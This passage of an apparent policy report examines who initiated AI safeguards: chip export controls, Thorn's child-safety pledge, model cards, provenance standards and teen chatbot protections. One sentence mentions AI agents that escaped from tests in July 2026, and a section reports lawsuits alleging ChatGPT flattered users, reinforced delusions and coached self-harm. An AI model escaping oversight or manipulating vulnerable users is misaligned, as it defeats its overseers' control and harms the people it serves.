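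Export controls select buyers by country rather than by how safely they develop AI, which weakens the comparison. An American developer with no safety framework can buy H200s without a licence, while a cautious Chinese laboratory needs one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes basing access on safety instead, through institutions modelled on nuclear arms control. Countries with their own frontier AI rules would refuse to send advanced chips to countries without them. The paper attributes the cooperation of chip-producing countries so far to shared concern about China and to their alliances with the United States.

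The controls may also increase the danger by adding pressure to race. A country that expects to lose access to foreign chips has more reason to build its own industry. The proposal for nuclear-style institutions acknowledges that non-proliferation encourages smuggling, domestic chip production and training methods that need less computing power. American developers can also point to China when they resist rules at home. This doesn't prove that the controls made the race worse, because China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 before the controls began.

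### What the controls achieved

Chip export controls can reduce catastrophic risk only if they limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) offers evidence that they did, finding that they raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China. A fixed limit also restricts buyers more as chips improve, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the growth in the performance of Nvidia's chips as impressive. The B200 has about 15 times the processing performance of the H20 but only 2.3 times that of the H200, so the January 2026 permission to export the H200 could close much of the gap for customers who get a licence.

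Smuggling reduces the gap further, but nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to one company, Megaspeed, but didn't get a number (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). According to a headline linked from The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, Nvidia chip sales to China connected with a former Megaspeed executive totaled more than $7 billion.

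Megaspeed shows how a company could avoid the licence requirement through its official nationality. Its ownership passed to a new Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after the bureau barred unlicensed sales to companies with headquarters in China. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but then won the Chinese company Alibaba as a major customer and bought billions of dollars of AI chips. Suppliers sent the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was officially Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

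In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was doing so. McGuire considers the case, at the very least, a massive compliance failure at Nvidia.

Less computing power would also have to make Chinese models less capable, and the evidence for that is weaker. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 beat on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

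*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 critique of the idea that racing requires weaker rules, cites opposing views of such results, including a Brookings commentary which argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. But DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal to sell to China until the 2023 revision, so the model is better evidence of a gap in the first rule than of the failure of the later ones. Efficient methods also help developers with unrestricted access to chips, who can apply them on a larger scale.

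Finally, for the controls to count as a safeguard, weaker Chinese models would have to make the world safer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the controls do not stop Chinese developers from distributing open-weight models worldwide. Once a model is public, a would-be bioterrorist can use it without a data centre in China. The agents that escaped from tests in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose chip purchases the controls do not restrict.

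Chip export controls have probably delayed some Chinese AI development, but there is no good evidence that they have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A long delay could still be valuable if governments used it to agree on safety rules.

### How companies lobbied

Nvidia has generally wanted looser controls. It publicly opposed the diffusion rule, and the April 2025 restrictions were expected to cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, but he also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and that Nvidia would comply with whatever the government decided.

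Anthropic, by contrast, supported the diffusion rule. In April 2025, it asked the Commerce Department to tighten the rule by reducing the number of chips that companies in middle-tier countries could buy without a licence. It also wanted more money for enforcement. This position fits Anthropic's warnings about dangerous AI, but it also suits its commercial interests, since the company competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips.

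Other companies focused on the details. The bureau received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. Some commenters said the rule was too complex for smaller firms to follow, and one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would replace excluded American ones. The bureau kept and widened the restrictions, but simplified the calculations and replaced a vague catch-all category with a specific list, as commenters had asked.

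The division between Nvidia and Anthropic matters here because the split is a generalisation about developers, and Nvidia, though it trains some models, resisted the controls mainly as a seller of chips. The leading developers had much less to lose, so their acceptance of chip controls is little evidence of whether they would accept similar limits on their own models.

### Who produced the controls

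The US government initiated the controls under authority Congress had given it in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. McGuire expects Congress to pass three more measures by the end of 2026, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China for at least 18 months.

Outside pressure influenced the timing of the latest rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, though officials had been preparing restrictions on remote access for some time.

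Officials also wrote most of the rules' content. The bureau consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before the 2022 rule and worked with them extensively on the 2023 thresholds. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule. None of these rules was based on a company safety framework, and the first predates all such frameworks.

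Chipmakers, server companies and data centres implement the controls by checking their customers. Nvidia has introduced Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang said that no company could stop it alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the controls, although McGuire argues that the Megaspeed case exposed the risks of leaving so much of the work to private companies. Congress is also examining the government's role. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the Senate committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

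Chip export controls are the clearest case so far of a state writing its own rules. If they count as a safeguard against catastrophe, they are the strongest evidence against the authorship reading. Whether they also count against the first-mover reading depends on which version is considered. The October 2022 rule came before any company framework but treated AI mainly as one use of powerful computers. The revision that named AI models as an aid to building weapons of mass destruction appeared in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's policy.

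## Do the child-safety-by-design pledges show developers producing present-harm safeguards?

The Safety by Design commitments of April 2024 may be an exception on the present-harm side of the split. Ten AI companies promised to stop their products from creating or spreading sexual images of children, and an eleventh joined in July. Some of their promises, such as testing models before release, went well beyond what the criminal law required. But two non-profits organised the pledge, and the images were already illegal.

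The non-profits were Thorn, which builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a network of people working on responsible technology. Thorn (2024) lists the first ten signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. The eleventh was Invoke, which makes image-generation software. Civitai hosts models that other people built, and Metaphysic makes AI video for film studios.

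xAI, Midjourney and Apple are not on the list. xAI signed the Seoul commitments a month later, so it was not opposed to voluntary pledges in general.

### Abuse images in training data

An image generator can learn to make abuse images from abuse images in its training data, or by combining things it learned separately, such as what children look like and what adult pornography looks like. Removing illegal images from the data deals only with the first route.

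The best-known evidence of the first problem came from David Thiel at Stanford in December 2023. He examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, which Stability AI had used to train versions of its Stable Diffusion generator. Thiel found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit that published the list, took it offline.

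Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the paper behind the pledge, cites Thiel's study as background for its advice on training data. But the project began before the study. *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, Thorn's comment to the US standards agency NIST, dates the organisation's working group with AI companies to July 2023, five months before the study.

### What the companies promised

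The pledge follows a model through three stages:

- In development, companies would remove abuse images from training data and report them to the authorities. They would also reduce the risk of a model combining children with adult sexual content, test whether it could produce abuse material, and mark its images and videos as AI-made.
- In deployment, they would block abusive prompts and outputs, let users report problems, and assess their own models before offering them to the public. Companies that host other people's models would try to keep out those that generate abuse images.
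- In maintenance, they would remove models built for abuse and "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images, from their platforms and search results. They would also fund research and keep fighting abuse material on their services.

Marking AI-made images matters because police use abuse images to find children who need rescuing, and realistic fakes can waste their time.

The companies kept some discretion. Meta adopted the principles "to be applied as appropriate" and noted that the promise to remove harmful models and services applied only to search engines and public hosts of other companies' models.

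### Who wrote the principles

Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, reports that Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, led the working group. The paper's cover credits the two non-profits and seven companies: Amazon's AI division, Civitai, Hugging Face, Inflection, Metaphysic, Stability AI and the outsourcing firm Teleperformance. Thorn's launch announcement (2024) also lists Anthropic.

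The paper's authors and the pledge's signatories were therefore different groups. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but neither list credits them as authors. Hugging Face and Inflection helped write the paper but did not sign the pledge. Teleperformance promised only to help its clients follow the principles.

In an interview for Marketplace's *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids*, Portnoff credited a public body, Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, with establishing the safety-by-design framework. She said Thorn's project added the detail needed to prevent this particular misuse of generative AI.

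Some of that detail became weaker during drafting. In its comment to NIST, written when the paper was nearly finished, Thorn told developers of both open and closed models not to mix images of children with adult sexual content in training data. The published paper limits that measure to developers of open-source models and to "best efforts". In the draft, a new version of a model after testing should no longer be able to produce abusive content in response to the same prompt, but the final paper changed this to "less able".

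The companies may have asked for these changes, but there were also practical reasons for them, since nobody can guarantee that a model has completely lost an ability. The pledge still commits every signatory to address the risk of combining the two kinds of content.

### What the companies reported

The signatories also promised to publish their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reports every three months, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. The other eight, including all the largest developers, chose to report once a year.

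The quarterly reports show that the work could stall. In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic reported no progress since July. Civitai cited other priorities, and Metaphysic was raising money. By January 2025, according to Thorn (2025), Civitai had detected more than 252,000 prompts that broke its rules. It had also removed 183 models optimised for making abuse images and banned 17,436 accounts, but it still did not assess new models before hosting them.

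*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), published in October 2025, is the first annual report on all 11 companies and covers the year to April. Companies could answer Thorn's survey, link to their existing reports, or do both. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI relied on links. If a company agreed, Thorn also listed the promises it had yet to fulfil. The sections on training data, testing and marking images include these lists only for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral.

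Some large developers gave more detail about their training data than others. Google said it had found abuse images while preparing datasets in 2025 and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Anthropic, which did not make image generators at the time, was still setting up hash-matching to compare files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI said only that it took steps to remove abuse images and other harmful content.

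Mistral reported that it had checked 100% of its datasets, but it used a general filter for nudity and other adult content. Thorn warned that such filters can miss abuse images, which do not always contain nudity. Mistral did not disclose how accurate its filter was. It also left image generation to another company, Black Forest Labs, which had not signed the pledge.

In *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, Thorn celebrated that companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to create abuse images and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports. Some of those reports covered material that had nothing to do with AI.

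These figures measure activity rather than success. To judge a filter, an outsider would need to know what share of abusive requests it caught:

share caught = requests blocked ÷ (requests blocked + requests missed)

Thorn's summary gives no number for the requests that companies missed. The companies' counts are also hard to compare. Invoke reported all 2,822 of its prohibited prompts to NCMEC, while Civitai detected about 90 times as many but filed 178 reports, all for confirmed AI-made abuse images.

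Thorn reported that almost no openly released models had durable marks of origin, and that model hosts and search engines did not consistently check for abusive tools. It had seen no meaningful measures to stop people using AI agents to automate sexual extortion or coding models to build nudify services. It also wanted more companies to address the risk of models combining children and sexual content, the subject of one of the measures that became weaker during drafting.

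Nobody independently checked the companies' claims. Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn did not confirm, investigate or audit them. Thorn also supplies detection software and advice to technology companies, and its paper lists its own product among the tools those companies could use. This is a reason to want a separate auditor, though it does not make Thorn's findings wrong.

By August 2026, Thorn's page of progress reports still listed no second annual report. Individual companies continued to announce new measures. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting abuse images that OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI also signed a new voluntary charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum.

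### Why testing was legally risky

Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to defeat it. To test whether an image generator will produce abuse images, someone has to request one, and may commit a crime if the generator produces it. Meta told Thorn that US federal law prohibits even attempting to create such an image, including for safety testing. The pledge therefore asks for testing only "within the bounds of law".

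Thorn's paper suggests an indirect test. A developer can check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic pictures of children. A model that does both, and is good at combining things it learned separately, can probably produce abuse images too. The test avoids making an illegal image, but it does not show whether a filter meant to block one works.

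British ministers described the problem more strongly. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), said that criminal liability meant developers "can't carry out safety testing on AI models". A minister told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The companies' reports suggest that the law limited testing but did not prevent it. Google wrote more than 19,000 prompts for its child-safety tests and assessed over 700,000 responses in 2024, though only "to the extent legally permissible". Some prompts tested whether text models would help with grooming, which a company can examine without creating an illegal image. The legal obstacle was greatest for image and video models.

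The criminal law therefore gave companies a strong reason to keep one of the pledge's main promises, to remove abuse images from their training data, since possessing those images is a crime. But it discouraged them from keeping another, to find out what their models could do.

### From pledge to law

The United Kingdom addressed the testing problem in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April. Ministers can now make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution, and attach conditions and fees. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the bill had originally covered only tests for abuse images. The government extended the power to tests for grooming advice, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

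The power took effect on 29 June 2026. It permits testing but does not require it, so developers still decide whether to test unless another law obliges them to.

The act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed or adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. It targets offenders who adapt existing models, sometimes to produce images of a particular child. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that it "will not criminalise AI developers".

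Thorn's comment to NIST had sorted models by how they come to produce abuse images, which helps show how far the new offence reaches.

| Type of model | Thorn's draft advice to hosts | The new British offence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised to make abuse images | Never host it | Covers it |
| Makes them if a user asks, or by accident | Do not host it until it has safeguards; if that is impractical, do not allow downloads | Does not normally cover it |
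| Cannot make them | No restriction | Does not cover it |

The second row includes many general-purpose image generators, so the offence does not cover a large part of what the pledge addresses. Other British rules cover some of it. According to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026), the act requires chatbots such as xAI's Grok to protect users from illegal content, including abuse images and sexual deepfakes.

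In January 2026, Grok caused the best-known AI image scandal of the period by producing sexualised pictures of real women, and in some cases of children, at the request of users on the social network X. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X that month. xAI, which makes Grok, had never signed the Safety by Design pledge, and Thorn had no way to hold it to the principles. Signing might not have prevented the images, since Civitai signed and still had to remove 183 abusive models. But the scandal shows why a government might not want to rely on voluntary pledges for these safeguards.

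Ofcom has since proposed a duty based on another of the pledge's themes. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that large platforms will have to look for previously unknown abuse images in content that users share publicly. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

US federal law already prohibited abuse images and required many online services to report those they found. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Like the British offence, the act does not regulate how developers train or test models.

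In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals for stronger US child-protection laws and industry standards. According to its *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), the proposals incorporate feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah. If legislators adopt them, a developer will have helped write public law on a present harm.

Thorn contributed to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and says it helped secure requirements that companies document how they remove abuse images from training data and treat such material as a systemic risk. The second claim is too strong, because signatories of the final Code can still conclude that the material does not qualify as a systemic risk. Even so, European law was already influencing Mistral, a signatory of the child-safety pledge, which told Thorn that it was designing its tests and its marking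 of AI-made images to meet the AI Act.

### Developers' safeguard or civil society's?

The pledges may be a true exception because of what the companies agreed to do. Portnoff told Marketplace it was fair to say that no such standards had existed before the pledge. AI companies helped write the principles, and signatories adopted them two years before Britain passed its act. Meta said it had already tested extensively for child exploitation, and a Google executive said the principles complemented the company's existing efforts.

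That last point also means the pledge deserves less credit. If Google and Meta would have filtered their data and tested their models anyway, they produced those safeguards on their own, and the pledge mainly made them public. Without independent checks, it is hard to tell how much signing changed what the companies did.

The opposing view is that developers carried out a standard set by others. An Australian regulator established the safety-by-design approach, Thorn led the drafting of the pledges, and criminal law had long prohibited child sexual abuse images. The non-profits also had to press for accountability, since most companies rejected quarterly reports.

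The five roles support this second view more than the first:

- Thorn and All Tech Is Human initiated the pledge.
- Thorn led the writing, with All Tech Is Human and about eight companies, several of which were not developers of leading models.
- Nothing made the pledge itself legally binding, though criminal law stood behind some of its promises, such as keeping abuse images out of training data.
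- The companies implemented it.
- Nobody enforced it. Thorn could publicise gaps, but only with a company's consent did it list which promises that company had not kept.

Thorn and METR are both small expert organisations that supplied a method developers adopted voluntarily, Thorn for the child-safety pledges and METR for company safety frameworks. Unlike METR's role, which counts against the authorship reading, Thorn's fits it, because under that reading we would expect civil society to help write present-harm safeguards.

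The pledge is still a partial exception because the companies helped write it. Whether it also contradicts the first-mover reading depends on which safeguard came first. Governments banned abuse images long before anyone could make them with AI, but developers promised to test their models for this danger before Britain gave them a safe legal way to do it.

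## Which other present-harm safeguards did developers produce, and under what pressure?

AI companies helped to write other present-harm safeguards besides the pledge on child-abuse imagery. They published tools for finding bias in 2018, a standard for tracing the origin of images in 2022 and an accord on election deepfakes in 2024. Since late 2024 they have also added protections for teenagers who use chatbots. The dates of these measures matter as much as their content, because a company that adds a safeguard on the day a bereaved family sues it may only be meeting someone else's demand.

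### Fairness tools

In October 2018, a team mostly at Google proposed the "model card" in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card explains what a model is for and reports its accuracy separately for different groups, such as women and men. A month earlier, IBM had released AI Fairness 360, free software for measuring and reducing bias in data and models.

No law required either of these. New York City had set up a task force on automated decisions in January 2018, but members of Congress did not propose requiring companies to assess their algorithms for bias until April 2019. The nearest pressure came from researchers. In February 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than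 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Gebru then joined Google and co-wrote the model-card paper.

Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), found that under that pressure the three companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points, though IBM's rate was still 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

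Developers produced model cards under less outside pressure, but nobody requires them to fill the cards in properly. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers were especially likely to leave out a model's limitations and test results.

### Election deepfakes and the origin of images

Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive election content at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They promised to assess their models for the risk, work on detecting and labelling fake audio, images and video of candidates, and tell the public what they were doing. The accord did not commit them to banning or removing such material.

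Public bodies acted before the accord. Texas and California passed laws against election deepfakes in 2019. Four weeks before the accord was signed, a robocall imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The US communications regulator declared AI voices in robocalls illegal eight days before the signing.

The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, found that signatories had taken some steps but that the accord gave outsiders little means of checking them. The relative calm of the 2024 elections is weak evidence that the accord worked. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in those elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. People could have produced the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

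Standards for recording the origin of images are more plausibly the industry's own work. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in February 2021 and published their first standard in January 2022. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record to a file, listing the tool that made the image and any later edits. Anyone can then check the record for tampering.

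The deepfake laws of 2019 punished certain content but did not require such records. California did not require large generative AI providers to mark their output until September 2024, so the legislature followed the industry on this measure.

The standard's main weakness is that the record is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips the data. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was not real.

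### Protections for young chatbot users

Developers' measures for teenagers followed outside events much more closely.

| Date | Outside pressure | Developers' measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI adds pop-ups that direct users to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
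| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; a Senate bill proposes banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces that it will bar under-18s from its chatbots |
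| January 2026 | Common Sense Media is campaigning for a ballot measure | OpenAI backs a merged measure and starts using age prediction |
| August 2026 | California's legislature is completing SB 1119 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | OpenAI defends its existing protections |

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia's suit accused the company and its founders of knowingly selling a predatory chatbot to children, according to the campaign group Common Sense Media (2024). TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company published its condolences and a list of new safety features as the suit became public. The December changes came just as quickly. Gülen (2024), in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations*, noted that parents still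 could not see how their children used the app.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the terms of SB 243, the state's first law specifically on companion chatbots. A company must have a published procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

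Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on 13 October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. *Too Much Chatter?*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, puts the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation. Newsom objected that the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using these products.

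Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced a ban of its own. It said that regulators had been asking about what teenagers might encounter, and it also faced the FTC's inquiry and the family suits. The ban took effect on 25 November, after the company had gradually shortened time limits, according to The Record's *Character.AI to prevent minors from accessing its chatbots*. Garcia doubted the ban would work, calling the company's age checks "meaningless" unless it explained how they worked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

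The ban also shrank the company's market. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI began bankruptcy proceedings, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

### From ballot proposals to SB 1119

OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, responded to the veto by proposing a ballot measure, and OpenAI then proposed a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version "largely reflected existing law", while Common Sense Media's added new bans on what children could use.

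The two merged their proposals on 9 January 2026, in a text that Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote. It required age checks and parental controls, and banned simulated romance with children. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue and let companies write their own rules.

The legislature then passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine, by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists the bill's main requirements. A company must assess the risks before releasing a new companion chatbot, and tell a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Only a parent can change default settings such as time limits. Independent auditors must report to the Attorney General. California therefore now requires audits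 of chatbots that children use, but not of the safety frameworks it requires under SB 53.

Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). In a letter to the governor, OpenAI (2026) said the law builds on measures it had "long supported" and cited ChatGPT for Teens as one of them.

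That product places users in a restricted version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists break reminders, quiet hours that parents can set, and a rule that the chatbot must not imply it has feelings. SB 1119 had contained similar provisions since at least April, four months before the launch.

Developers also influenced legislation. The April draft required companies to alert parents whose accounts were linked to their child's, a feature OpenAI had offered since the previous September. The draft also set a default limit of 48 hours on how long a chatbot could keep records of a child's conversations. In summarizing the final bill, its authors referred more loosely to "limitations on persistent conversational memory", and OpenAI's letter praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of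 memory". OpenAI may have won that change, although the bill's authors had negotiated with many groups.

OpenAI's support for the law did not protect it from lawsuits. Florida had been the first state to sue, in June, and British Columbia followed in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves, which adds a catastrophic-risk demand to a case about present harm.

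OpenAI replied that its protections were ahead of those in many other AI products and that rules should apply to the whole industry. The states may have had reason to expect results from their lawsuit. In August, Meta had agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

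There is little independent evidence on how well the new protections work. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standards, after it worked with more than 170 mental-health experts. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a small outside test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during conversations designed to look high-risk.

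### Was it the company's own idea?

Three kinds of evidence help distinguish a company's own initiative from a response to pressure. Timing is the easiest to find, but a company can finish a long-planned feature in the same week as a lawsuit. Internal documents are better, because they can show what the company intended before anyone complained. In August 2025, for example, Reuters published Meta guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, a passage Meta removed after Reuters asked about it. The third is whether companies that had not been sued or investigated did the same thing, although fear of a lawsuit can influence them too.

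OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

The timing suggests that OpenAI acted under pressure. Raine, who was 16, had died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. That day, the company promised parental controls "soon" and admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). A week later it promised the controls within a month. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then wrote to demand immediate action, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. At the time, OpenAI needed both of them to accept its restructuring.

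But OpenAI had some work under way before the suit. It had announced break reminders and other changes three weeks earlier, though eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025) notes that these followed months of scrutiny. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says the company had begun building family features "earlier this year". Even if that is right, the work started after Garcia's suit had shown every chatbot company that it might face a similar one.

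So far, only OpenAI's own statements support its account of when it started. Dated product plans could settle the question, and the families' lawsuits may eventually reveal some.

Some companies had safeguards for minors before Garcia sued, but parental controls at four others followed pressure from regulators, families or the press. Google opened its Bard chatbot to teenagers in November 2023 with extra content filters, almost a year before the suit, and Anthropic has limited Claude to adults since 2023. Snap let parents switch off its chatbot in January 2024, three months after the British privacy regulator threatened to stop the company offering it. Character.AI and OpenAI added parental controls after families sued them, and Meta announced its controls after the Reuters story and the start of the FTC's inquiry.

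The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had planned some family features and the lawsuit made it release them sooner. It is harder to tell whether the company would have added the distress alerts without the lawsuit.

### Which measures are exceptions?

Model cards and the provenance standard are exceptions to the split. Companies wrote most of the content and adopted it before any law required it, although researchers had drawn attention to bias and a public broadcaster helped found the provenance coalition. OpenAI's early training against self-harm advice is another exception. The company dates it to early 2023, and the report published with GPT-4 that March already listed such advice among the harms OpenAI had tested for.

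The election accord is a partial exception, since the companies chose their own promises but made them years after the first state laws. Corrections to facial-analysis software, Character.AI's ban and most parental controls are better described as developers doing what researchers, families and officials had demanded. Age prediction belongs in the same group, because OpenAI announced it five days after the FTC opened its inquiry.

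The burden on companies may explain part of the difference. A model card or a signed image file places little burden on the company that adopts it, and others can ignore it. Barring teenagers or alerting their parents can drive away users, and companies mostly took those steps once refusing also hurt their business.

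## How do the exceptions weigh against the whole record of safeguards?

A few exceptions would matter little if hundreds of other safeguards followed the pattern. The closest thing to a full record is a map of more than 1,000 AI governance documents by researchers at MIT and CSET. It shows which risks public bodies write about, but its coverage of company documents is too patchy to show what share of safeguards came from developers.

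### What the documents cover

The researchers took the documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and policies. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced the latest version in April, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative based that version on the archive as of 23 March 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 risks. For each risk, a document scored 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for clear measures against the risk, usually described in a paragraph or more.

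According to CSET, the researchers chose the model by comparing five language models with six human reviewers. But that test used only six documents, and a systematic validation is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses governance language. An earlier version, the initiative's *AI Governance Map*, told readers to disregard the result for "governance failure" because the model had applied the category incorrectly.

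*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026.

| Topic | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
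| Privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |

One document can mention several topics, so adding up the rows can count the same document more than once. Between 123 and 161 documents mention at least one of the two catastrophic topics, and between 184 and 271 mention at least one of the two present harms. The count for weapons and cyberattacks is either 112 or 160, because the paper's appendix appears to swap the definitions of that category and fraud.

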